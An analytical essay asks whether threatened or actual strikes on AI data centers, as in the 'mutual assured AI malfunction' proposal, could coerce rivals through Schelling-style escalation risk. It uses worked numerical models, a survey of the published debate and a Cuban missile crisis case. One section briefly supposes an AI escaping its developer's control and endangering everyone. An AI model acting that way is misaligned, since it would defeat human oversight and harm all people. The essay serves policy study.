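# Whether strikes on AI data centers carry enough escalation risk to coerce

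## What Schelling's mechanism requires

In international politics, coercion means getting another state to act, or to refrain from acting, by threatening it with harm. States with nuclear weapons find it surprisingly hard to coerce one another, because a state that inflicted the greatest harm it could would bring about its own destruction too. Since 2025, some strategists have asked whether a government that fears a rival's AI project could make the rival stop by sabotaging or bombing the project's data centers, or by threatening to. The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A great power could survive the loss of a data center, so whether the threat of losing one would make it stop depends a good deal on the escalation risk. This is the chance that an attack leads to a much larger war, above all a nuclear one, that neither side chose.

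A frontier AI data center is a site, usually a campus of several buildings, that houses the specialized chips a company uses to train and run its most capable AI models. The largest hold hundreds of thousands of chips and draw about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor, so they also need their own substations or power plants and extensive cooling. The industry uses "compute" to mean chips, data centers and power together. Training a new model can occupy much of a site for months. The finished model is a set of files, which the company can copy to other places. Most of these sites belong to private firms and also serve ordinary customers. They are fixed and hard to hide, and they contain no nuclear weapons. The prospect of superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would tempt a rival to attack one, because superintelligence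 might give an advantage to whoever had it first.

### Kinds of threat

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which uses a threat to keep a rival from starting something, from compellence, which uses a threat to make a rival stop or undo something already under way. A driver who parks across a road deters oncoming drivers, because they must now decide whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car to move has a harder task, because he must set things up so that a collision will happen unless it moves. Branislav Slantchev's lecture notes *Credible Commitments* attribute the difference to timing, initiative and monitoring. A deterrent threat can stay in place indefinitely, while a demand to stop needs a deadline and a way to check compliance.

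Demands about AI would mostly be compellent, because the leading companies train models more or less continuously and a rival would usually be objecting to work in progress. Compliance would also be hard to check, since a company could stop a training run at one site and continue at another.

Threats also work in different ways. Denial makes a rival's project fail, while punishment leaves the project possible but harms the rival for pursuing it. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book on nuclear coercion, that a target is more likely to concede when it faces certain defeat or when winning would be too damaging, and that nuclear weapons are poor tools for coercion. A preventive strike, which aims to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have, works mainly by denial. Brinkmanship coerces by deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster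 until one side gives way. An attack on a data center could combine denial, punishment and brinkmanship, which makes it easy to attribute an effect to the risk of war when the damage produced it.

### From a threat of suicide to a threat of risk

Suppose that two states each have a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. Each can ensure that the other would lose more than it could gain from any war. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2003) asked why these capabilities do not simply cancel out. Neither government can credibly threaten a penalty that would also destroy itself. A deliberate nuclear first strike over anything short of national survival would be "tantamount to suicide", as Schram (2025) puts it in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, and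 the threatened government knows this.

Schelling proposed getting around this problem by threatening a risk of war instead of war itself. A government that would never choose to start a war can still begin a confrontation that might get out of hand. He called this the threat that leaves something to chance, and it differs from other threats in that "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control." Chance can enter through a false alarm, an ally or subordinate who acts without permission, or governments making decisions in a hurry with poor information. A vague warning that one might retaliate does not qualify, because it leaves the choice with the threatener, and the target will guess that a sane government would rather let the matter drop.

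In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling describes two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because the rope would pull both over. But either can move closer to the edge, or onto loose gravel, which puts both at risk of a fall that neither wants. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the brink is a curved slope that gets steeper toward the drop, and nobody can say exactly how slippery it is at any point. If the ground were level up to a clean edge, a climber could stand an inch from the drop safely, so moving there wouldn't frighten the other.

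The same reasoning changed how Schelling understood limited war. A small war between great powers inflicts direct losses and raises the chance of a general war, so threatening one can be worthwhile even for a side that expects to lose the fighting. If the threat fails, risking a general war is also less dangerous than having threatened a certain one. If one side creates a one-in-twenty chance of general war and the other presses on, the odds are still nineteen to one that both avoid it. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) add that strategists have to use the smallest threat that will work, because a threat may fail or be carried out by accident. If threats always worked, they could be any size, because they would never have to be carried out.

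Compellence often requires the threatener to begin the punishment and continue it until the target acts, so the risk accumulates while the target decides. Schelling's example was a 1% risk of enormous disaster for each week of defiance. Over a year, the cumulative risk is about 41%. That is far too high for most purposes, so the method suits only demands that the target can meet quickly.

From this it is possible to list what the mechanism needs:

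- The risk has to be partly outside both governments' control. If the attacker can end the danger whenever it likes, the target need only wait.
- Both sides have to share it and recognize it. A danger that the target has not noticed exerts no pressure.
- It has to rise in steps. Schelling imagined a driver who speeds up to make an armed hitchhiker throw away his gun. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would have nothing to threaten with.
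- It has to fall when the target complies.

Schelling put the last of these into algebra. Let each side's gain from getting its way be 1, and let disaster cost the target X and the threatener Y. Write π for the chance of disaster if the target defies the threat, and aπ for the chance that disaster strikes even though the target complies. The threat works only if

1/(1 + X) < π < 1/[a(1 + Y)].

If π is below the lower limit, the target prefers to defy the threat, and if it is above the upper limit, the threatener would do better to make no threat. When X and Y are both 99 and a is one half, π has to lie between 1% and 2%. If a rises to 1, so that complying makes the target no safer, the two limits meet and the threat is not worth making. Schelling accepted that for some values no workable threat exists.

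A single strike on a data center poorly meets one requirement on this list, that the target can reduce the danger by complying. After the strike, complying reduces the danger only if the attacker plans more strikes and would call them off. The first strike therefore matters for coercion mainly as evidence about later ones.

### Powell's contest of resolve

Powell turned Schelling's climbers into a model in which two states compete by accepting risk. At each point, a state can quit or stay in and accept a somewhat greater chance that events run out of control. He defined a state's resolve, R, as the largest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it would accept in order to prevail. Resolve is higher when a state has more to gain by winning or more to lose by giving way, and lower when the disaster would be worse.

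In a simplified model, winning is worth W, giving way is worth A, and disaster is worth −D. A state will accept a risk r of disaster as long as (1 − r)W − rD is greater than A, so its limit is R = (W − A)/(W + D). With W at 50, A at zero and D at 1,000, R is a little under 5%. Even a government that cares a great deal about winning will accept only a fairly small risk of catastrophe.

Powell finds that brinkmanship crises happen only when the balance of resolve is uncertain. If both sides know which of them has more resolve, the less resolute state can see that it would eventually back down, so it does better to back down before running any risk. The balance of resolve over AI projects seems uncertain, since no government has much of a record from which others could judge how much risk it would run to keep its own project or stop another state's.

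Some critics have objected that leaders in real nuclear crises are cautious and do not raise the risk eagerly. Powell replied that the model does not require eagerness. States may hate raising the risk but hate backing down more. A leader's visible reluctance after an attack therefore would not show that the mechanism had failed.

Military strength hardly matters in this version of the theory. Powell's later *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) adds it by assuming that a state that commits more force improves its odds in the fighting but also raises the nuclear risk. Where that trade-off is sharp, conflict becomes less likely at high levels of violence and more likely at low levels. Sabotage of a data center would count as low-level conflict.

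In Schram's model, the chance that a conflict ends in a nuclear exchange is the weekly nuclear hazard multiplied by the number of weeks the conflict is expected to last. At Schelling's 1% a week, a ten-week conflict carries a 10% risk and a one-day conflict about 0.14%. States that fear escalation may therefore hit harder to end the conflict sooner. A data center raid that is over in an hour and goes unanswered leaves very little time for escalation, which weakens the case that such strikes would coerce through risk. Schram does leave open the possibility that rapid decision-making or a bigger opening blow raises the danger, which would counteract the lower risk of a short conflict.

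### Do leaders ever lose control?

The main objection to Schelling's mechanism is that, short of a doomsday machine, a leader must consciously choose to use nuclear weapons even after the worst provocation, as *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) points out. Radar operators make mistakes and pilots stray, but no such incident launches missiles by itself. If leaders are rational, they will stop short, and if everyone knows this, there is no real gamble. Powell argued in 1985 that the threat that leaves something to chance relies on someone acting irrationally at some point. Schelling's strategy also assumes that inadvertent war is a strong possibility, according to a contributor to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, who cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's warning about the danger of scholars and strategists dealing in lofty abstractions.

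Pauly and McDermott still see real risk in brinkmanship, but they locate the chance in the leader's decision. They count accidents as one source of risk, along with leaders' imperfect control of themselves and of other people. A frightened or humiliated leader may do what a calm one would not, and neither the rival nor the leader can be sure beforehand. On this account, the probability of disaster is the chance that an attack sets off a serious incident multiplied by the chance that a leader answers it with full escalation. If the first is 30% and the second is 20%, the risk is 6%. With a steadier leader, for whom the second is 5%, the risk falls to 1.5%. This seems the better reading of the mechanism, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a crisis with many accidents can still carry little risk if leaders are determined to ignore them.

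Matthew Kroenig disputes Schelling's premise that a disaster would fall on both sides alike. By Pauly and McDermott's account, he holds that a state with a superior arsenal can limit the damage to itself and so will run more risk in a crisis. A superior arsenal matters less where both sides' forces would survive a first strike.

Not every confrontation between nuclear powers is a contest in brinkmanship. Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald, in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), sort crises by whether either side has reason to use nuclear weapons first and by whether leaders can control escalation. In their scheme, brinkmanship describes crises with weak incentives for first use and poor control. When incentives are weak and control is good, leaders stay confident that nobody will cross the nuclear threshold (the point at which a state would use nuclear weapons, or has said that it might),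 and conventional military strength tends to decide the outcome. When incentives are strong and control is good, states escalate deliberately, step by step. The most dangerous crises combine strong incentives with poor control.

Bell and Macdonald's indicators of control are firm command over nuclear forces, red lines that both sides understand, working channels of communication, and little mixing of nuclear and conventional forces. The last indicator relates to entanglement, in which nuclear and non-nuclear missions share sites, networks or weapons, so an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. An isolated strike on a commercial data center, with communication channels open, could easily be a controllable crisis. The strike would then have to coerce almost entirely through the damage it does, because it would create little of the escalation risk that Schelling's mechanism requires.

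*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that conventional force succeeds against a nuclear power when the challenger has a strong nuclear retaliatory capability and a limited option that can achieve its military purpose without crossing certain escalation thresholds. A planner who followed this advice would try to keep the risk of escalation down, whereas one who followed Schelling would want some of that risk to remain.

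### A worked example

How much danger would be enough? The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. A state is running an AI project worth V to it. It thinks there is a chance q that a rival will attack, and a chance s that an attack would stop the project. An attack would do direct damage C and carry a chance p of a disaster costing D. Giving up the project is worth zero. The target continues if

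(1 − qs)V > q(C + pD).

The left side is the value of the project, reduced by the chance of losing it to an attack. The right side is the expected damage plus the expected cost of disaster. The attacker gains B from stopping the project, pays other costs K (retaliation short of disaster, say, or lost trade), and faces the same disaster. It strikes if

sB > K + pD.

If V is 50, q 0.5, s 0.8, C 10, D 1,000, B 100 and K 10, the project is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 to the target, and the expected cost of continuing is 5 + 500p. The target therefore gives up once p is above 5%. The attacker's gain is 80 and its cost is 10 + 1,000p, so it is willing to strike only while p is below 7%. The threat works when p is between 5% and 7%. Below 5%, the target carries on. It would also carry on above 7% if it understood that the attacker would not go through with the strike.

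| Case | Target gives up if p is above | Attacker will strike if p is below | Does any value work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 5% | 7% | Yes, 5% to 7% |
| V doubled to 100 | 11% | 7% | No |
| V and B both doubled | 11% | 15% | Yes, 11% to 15% |
| Starting values, but s cut to 0.4 | 7% | 3% | No |

If the project's value to its owner doubles, no level of risk is both high enough to make the owner yield and low enough for the attacker to accept. If the attacker's stake doubles as well, such a level exists again, but it is more than one in ten. The two values would probably rise together, since a project that promised its owner a decisive advantage would alarm the rival for the same reason. The threat can therefore still work when the stakes are high on both sides, but both governments must be prepared to run a greater risk.

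Making the disaster worse (raising D) lowers both limits of the window in proportion, but does not affect whether a window exists, as long as the disaster is equally bad for both sides. If D is 10,000, the window runs from 0.5% to 0.7%.

The chance of stopping the project, s, matters more because it affects both the attacker and the target. With the other starting values unchanged, the window closes when s falls to two thirds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that big data centers will eventually not be needed to advance the frontier, as algorithms and hardware improve and developers learn to spread training over many sites. If so, s will decline over time, making strikes less attractive to the attacker and less frightening to the target.

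If the target were certain of attack (q = 1), continuing would be worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 and the direct damage would also be 10. Denial and punishment would then be enough to make the project not worth pursuing, even with no risk of war. In this example, escalation risk is needed to make up for the target's doubt that the attack will come.

The two governments may also disagree about p. Suppose the attacker puts it at 6% and the target at 3%, which is too low to make the target stop. The attacker then strikes, and both sides run the risk even though the threat failed to coerce the target. Schelling conceded that such odds are always "a matter of judgment", and governments have little experience of attacks on data centers to base that judgment on.

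### Four questions for any case

Nobody can observe p directly. A crisis that ends quietly does not show that it was low, any more than surviving one round of Russian roulette shows that the game is safe (the comparison is Schelling's). What historians and analysts can examine are the conditions that would produce it, and the behavior that it ought to produce. That gives four questions to put to each threat or attack:

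1. Did the attack start events that neither government controlled? Deliberate retaliation does not count unless it set off something that its authors had not chosen.
2. How fast did those events move? The length of the confrontation matters, and so does the time that leaders had to think before each decision.
3. How near did they come to nuclear forces, whether through alerts, through entanglement, or through damage to the weapons themselves and the systems that command them?
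4. Did that risk change the target's conduct? A target may stop because its equipment lies in ruins or because repairs cost too much. Schelling's mechanism gets the credit only if the target gave way, at least in part, for fear of where the confrontation was heading.

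## The 2025 proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in early 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival's AI project that seems about to give its owner lasting dominance, and they think governments should accept this vulnerability and base deterrence on it. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

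### Why a rival's superintelligence would be intolerable

On this argument, a rival's superintelligence could threaten a state's survival in two ways. If the rival kept control of it, the rival could invent weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, perhaps including some that defeat nuclear deterrence. If the rival lost control, the AI could endanger everyone, including the rival's allies. Promises would not remove the threat, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

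An AI project is more alarming the further ahead of its rivals it could get. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney, who both worked at a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was only about six months behind the United States. They doubted that so small a lead would let either country dominate the other. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could grow quickly during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and act.

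Others doubt that there would be a recognizable moment to act. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers it plausible that a recursion would move too fast for any response. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects many small steps that come sooner in some fields than in others, so no single one offers dominance or clearly justifies an attack. By October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung had written in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the early stages of a self-reinforcing process had arguably begun, given how much engineering AI coding agents were doing. This makes a recursion more plausible, but it also suggests that one could begin without crossing an obvious threshold.

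### From spying to strikes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder. States would first spy on a rival's project. They could then sabotage it covertly, launch open cyberattacks on it, or strike its data centers and power supply. The highest step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, extends the list to nuclear weapons, but thinks China would be far less likely to use the most severe options.

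As MIRI explains, an escalation ladder gives the target chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough. It can also help show that the attacker is serious. Hendrycks and Khoja think attacks would be effective for now because frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat for developers to put them underground easily.

The proposal comes with several measures to make all this less dangerous:

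- Governments would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate, and keep the discussion going as the technology changed.
- They would build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people.
- They would avoid hardening AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could take for a drastic escalation.
- They would accept inspections and other forms of verification, which would make them less dependent on espionage.

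### Loss of the project or fear of war?

Sabotage could deter AI projects even without escalation risk. If China could ruin any American training run that came close to superintelligence, and everyone knew it, an American attempt would be a waste of money. This is deterrence by denial, and it would work even if a war between the two countries were impossible.

Hendrycks and Khoja mostly describe MAIM as preemption, and they compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. Strategists usually reserve "preemption" for striking an enemy who is about to attack, so most MAIM attacks would be preventive strikes. MAD depends on retaliation, but a MAIM attack comes before the rival has attacked anyone, so Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that MAIM does not need retaliation. They say it does not need attribution either, because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back,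 whoever the saboteur might be.

Other writers give escalation a larger role. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes MAIM as resting on credible threats of sabotage and "the risk of uncontrollable escalation". Delaney reconstructs the argument in three steps: China expects that an American superintelligence would leave it nearly powerless, it therefore attacks American AI projects, and the United States backs down "rather than risk WW3". Delaney gives the first step a 70% chance and each of the others 60%, if the earlier ones have happened. Together, these give about a 25% chance that China delays American AI by at least six months and the United States backs down. The last step relies partly on fear of war and partly on denial, since Delaney also thinks a determined China could do considerable damage without nuclear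 weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that denial can work without attribution, but brinkmanship requires it, so covert sabotage can hardly coerce in Schelling's way. A developer that mistakes a ruined training run for a software fault loses some progress, but it does not know that anyone wants it to stop, or that stopping would reduce a danger of war. If it suspects sabotage, it may blame the wrong country, which adds to the danger without pressing the developer to meet the saboteur's demand. An open strike on a data center, higher on the escalation ladder, makes it plain that a confrontation has begun, so it could work through brinkmanship.

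### The cost of halting and the cost of being attacked

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that MAIM's threat of denial would stop a rival, even if the threat were credible. They argued that halting would have "essentially the same costs" as being attacked, a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, because the state would lose its program either way. If so, the state might as well continue and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

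Suppose, as in the previous section's worked example, that an attack would certainly stop the project (s = 1) and do no other harm. The target then continues if (1 − q)V > 0, where V is the project's value to it and q is the chance of an attack. This is true whenever q is less than 1. Even at a 90% chance of attack, the target does better to continue, because a 10% chance of success is worth more than none.

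Escalation risk matters even if MAIM works mainly by denial, because a small chance of disaster can make halting the better choice for the target. If V is 50 and the target is nearly sure of being attacked (q = 0.9), continuing is worth 5. If an attack also brings a chance p of a disaster with a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from that disaster is 900p, so halting is better once p is above about 0.6%. If the target thinks an attack is only as likely as not, p has to exceed 5%.

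Other losses can also make being struck worse than complying. A strike would destroy billions of dollars' worth of hardware, whereas a developer who stops a training run keeps the chips and can reuse them. A state that has not yet started a project would save the money it would have spent. The RAND objection is therefore strongest against a demand to stop a project that is nearly finished. But if the project would bring anything like lasting dominance, even billions of dollars would be small by comparison, and few harms other than a great-power war would be on the same scale.

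The objection is even stronger if the attacker keeps building its own superintelligence, because a target that gave in would then face the domination it feared. Delaney expects that China would probably agree to limit its own projects if it were worried enough to attack American ones. If China attacked while racing ahead with its own, the United States would be more likely to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even against a rival that would not stop. Repeated sabotage would show the rival how seriously others took its project, and protecting the project would use up money and effort. They also want threats to focus on especially dangerous methods, such as a recursion, so that the rival could avoid an attack by using less risky ones.

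The last of these points is the most persuasive, because it means the target gives up less by complying. Suppose the target can keep a slower program worth 10 if it gives up the full project worth 50. At a 90% chance of attack, the full project has an expected value of 5, so the target does better by complying even without any risk of war. The attacker would need to distinguish a recursion from ordinary AI research, though, and that gets harder as AI agents do more of the ordinary research.

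Hendrycks and Khoja also consider a rival that hardens its project and refuses to negotiate. Other states would then have good evidence of its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps". They don't specify these steps, but a state that has already failed to stop the project by sabotage has few options left except heavier attacks or threats against something else the rival values. Either would bring back the escalation risk that denial was supposed to avoid.

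MIRI reaches much the same point by questioning whether sabotage would work. After an attack on a training run, developers can restart from a saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In two sets of tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed but did not stop them. Such exercises are weak evidence about what governments would do, but they suggest that s could be well below 1. A delay might not deter a state that expects either to dominate or to be dominated, so MIRI thinks the threat would have to include broader punishment, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. In Schelling's theory, that risk would give the threat its force, but MIRI sees it as a reason to prefer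 earlier limits, such as those on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers.

### What the safeguards do to the threat

Several of the safeguards would make an attack less likely to start a war. An attack on a remote data center would kill fewer people, and Delaney recommends remote sites partly because they lower escalation risk. If both governments know the escalation ladder and the red lines, the target can tell how far the attacker means to go. Bell and Macdonald include clear red lines and open communication among the conditions they associate with a controllable crisis. But if every step is safe and well marked, the attacker can escalate without frightening the target, just as a climber in Schelling's example can stand close to a drop without frightening the other climber if the ground is level up to a clean edge.

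With the worked example's starting values, the attacker's net gain from a strike is 70 − 1,000p, and the target gives up once it thinks the chance of an attack is above 50/(50 + 1,000p).

| Escalation risk (p) | Attacker's net gain from striking | Target gives up if it puts the chance of attack above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 100% (so it never does) |
| 1% | 60 | 83% |
| 3% | 40 | 63% |
| 6% | 10 | 45% |

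As the risk of escalation falls, a strike becomes more attractive to the attacker and less frightening to the target. At a 6% risk, the target gives way even if it thinks an attack is slightly less likely than not, but at 1% it has to be fairly sure an attack is coming. A safer threat could still work, since it is easier to believe that a government will do something that carries little risk. But the attacker might have to carry out several strikes to convince the target, even though the proposal is meant to prevent attacks.

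Verification lowers the danger that remains after the target complies. Arnold's AI Frontiers essay describes how the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Each government might also fear that the other was about to make such a mistake and decide to strike first. Stopping its project would do little to protect a state if its rival could not tell that it had stopped.

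In Schelling's algebra, this danger raises *a*, the share of the risk that remains when the target complies. In the earlier example, raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the upper limit from 2% to 1.25%, which leaves little room above the lower limit of 1% for a threat to work. Inspections could lower *a* again, which would help a threat based on the risk of war as well as one based on denial. Remote sites and clear escalation ladders help only denial, because they make strikes less risky and therefore less frightening.

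Hendrycks and Khoja would probably not regard the loss of that fear as a defect. They want MAIM to make relations between the great powers more stable, and they argue that most of the danger comes from the race to superintelligence. They expect that without agreed limits, states would attack early and on poor information. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models. In their view, the vulnerability of AI projects is enough to deter states, and escalation risk should be reduced. This position is consistent as long as sabotage reliably stops projects, which helps to explain why they object to hardening projects against attack. If sabotage only delays projects, they have to accept less deterrence or support more escalatory attacks.

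Hendrycks and Khoja do see some value in uncertainty. American generals have indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and they note that no rival seems eager to find out exactly where the line is. This resembles Schelling's threat, but an unclear red line still leaves the decision to retaliate with the government that drew it. It creates a shared risk only if the other side might cross the line by mistake or the government might respond in a way it did not intend.

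### Deterring the saboteur

An attacker would also risk war, which is a large part of why Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM threats would be credible. They cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on a data center would be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination than nuclear war.

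The United States could try to strengthen that preference. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy of promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, hardening them, and making their progress difficult to judge from outside. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM without well-coordinated red lines. One reader, defending MAIM in a comment under their article, calls the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and accepts it as plausible but destabilizing. In the worked example, the threat would succeed if it convinced the attacker that p was above 7%. But an attacker that thought the United States was bluffing would strike anyway, and the United States would then have to choose between war and a humiliating retreat.

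Wildeford and Delaney also compare AI with the conditions that made MAD work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, both sides would know who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons would survive for a devastating reply. AI progress is gradual and partly hidden, a saboteur may be hard to identify, and the sabotage may fail. Hendrycks and Khoja object that a strategy of preemption should not be judged by attribution and reliable retaliation. That is a fair answer if the aim is denial, but a rival's progress would still be hard to see. A state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that imprecise rules can still restrain people, as laws that use terms such as "reasonable" do, and that a limited act of sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line.

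When Wildeford and Delaney wrote, governments treated training an AI model as normal and launching missiles at a data center as unacceptable. Wildeford and Delaney thought MAIM would require those attitudes to change. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that change as more officials come to see superintelligence as a danger, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

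Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War peace. Neither superpower could gain from striking first because the other could always retaliate, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal response to a threatening project. The 2025 RAND commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that a state close to superintelligence might hurry to finish before anyone could attack, and doubts that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets without nuclear weapons. Mazarr suggests that the two countries instead pledge not to attack each other's AI development and make their own AI systems resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor resilience. In the worked example, resilience would lower s. If the target put the chance of an attack at 50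 percent, no level of escalation risk would make a threat work once s fell to two thirds. If the target was certain of being attacked, s would have to fall to one third.

### Would racing be more dangerous?

Even if MAIM is dangerous, an unrestrained race could be worse. *Against racing to AGI* identifies nuclear risks in both. In a race, AI might help a state find its rival's submarines and missiles, or lead militaries to make decisions too fast for anyone to calm a crisis. Governments that feared losing their nuclear weapons would have to take ambiguous warnings more seriously, and would have less time for negotiations that might reduce the danger.

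Deterrence could lead to war too. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, and a government might order one because it wrongly believed that a particular data center was training a dangerous model. Because better security would make milder attacks less effective and push a determined attacker toward more severe ones, Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to racing should not seek the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security would also make models easier to steal. The same commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's article counts theft as a way to reduce a rival's lead, so it might make an attack less necessary.

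*Against racing to AGI* also points out that MAIM requires the important governments to already believe in it. A government that does not take the threat seriously might cross a line without realizing how its rival would react. The paper favors international cooperation and does not rule out deterrence, but it does not conclude whether deterrence or racing carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

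Hendrycks and Khoja answer that racing would lead to attempts at sabotage in any case, so the choice is whether those attacks have any agreed limits. This is convincing if governments would attack each other's AI projects anyway. If they would not, organizing deterrence around sabotage could create a danger that would not otherwise exist. Mazarr judged that neither Washington nor Beijing was behaving as if it faced a sudden strategic defeat. Rendall and colleagues likewise judge that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, but they worry that the United States could provoke it into doing so, and they quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

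## The Cuban missile crisis as the standard of comparison

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began installing nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach much of the United States. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and President John F. Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October.

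The quarantine could not remove the missiles already in Cuba. In Schelling's account, it put pressure on Khrushchev by making it more likely that somebody would start shooting. Kennedy's demand resembled a demand to halt an AI project, because he wanted a rival to abandon work that was nearly finished and had only days before the missiles would be ready to fire.

### Alerts and weapons in the field

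American forces around the world went to DEFCON 3 as Kennedy spoke. The DEFCON scale runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 when nuclear war is imminent. On 24 October, the day the quarantine took effect, Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and long-range missiles, went to DEFCON 2 and kept about an eighth of its B-52 bombers in the air. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) count this step as an implicit nuclear threat.

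Kennedy's government wanted the Soviets to notice the higher alert, but the alert also had effects that nobody in Washington had chosen. For example, fighter planes in Alaska carried nuclear-tipped missiles because standard alert procedures called for them.

Soviet forces also posed dangers, most of them unknown to the Americans. Besides the missiles that Kennedy wanted removed, Soviet troops in Cuba had nearly a hundred nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which an American invasion force would have faced. Moscow had told its commander there, General Issa Pliyev, not to use them without permission, but the warheads had no coded locks. Four Soviet diesel submarines in the western Atlantic each carried one nuclear torpedo. The U.S. Navy hunted the submarines without knowing about these torpedoes, as Burr and Blanton (2002) note in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile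 Crisis*.

### 27 October

At about 11:20 a.m. Washington time on 27 October, a Soviet antiaircraft battery shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Two Soviet generals had given the order without Moscow's approval after failing to reach Pliyev, but Kennedy's advisers assumed Moscow had approved it. They had agreed days earlier that the United States would bomb a battery that shot down a U-2, but Kennedy put off the attack.

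Around noon, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace over eastern Siberia. Its pilot had been collecting air samples near the North Pole and had lost his way. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters armed with nuclear missiles left Alaska to escort him home. The two groups never met. If they had, each American pilot would have been physically able to fire a nuclear weapon on his own.

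In the third incident, American destroyers began dropping practice depth charges at about five in the afternoon to make the submarine B-59 surface. Washington had sent Moscow a notice explaining the signal, but it apparently never reached the submarines. John Peterson, an American officer who took part in the hunt, later acknowledged that the charges might have sounded very different to the sailors below, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

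B-59 had nearly exhausted its batteries and surfaced shortly before nine. In the National Security Archive's reconstruction (2022), American planes flew 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower, shone searchlights on it and fired cannon past it. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and told his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, was still on the tower. He saw that the Americans were signaling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

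Some of this rests on late and secondhand testimony. The officers who described Savitsky's order had not been on the tower, and Arkhipov avoided the question of nuclear weapons when he spoke about the incident in 1997. In *Exposed*, a popular account in The National Interest, Arkhipov argues with Savitsky before the submarine surfaces. According to that account, he had a say only because he happened to be on board, and two officers could otherwise have launched the torpedo by themselves. Arkhipov's remarks imply that a captain could use his weapons in wartime. If so, Savitsky, who mistakenly thought war had begun, would also have thought he had the authority to fire.

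The crew of B-59 may have come closer to using a nuclear weapon than anyone else did that day, but the incident put no pressure on Khrushchev. The Americans did not know what had happened on board, and the submarine commanders left it out of the report they drafted for Moscow and kept it quiet for almost 40 years. By contrast, both leaders heard about the two U-2 incidents within a day.

### How chance works through people

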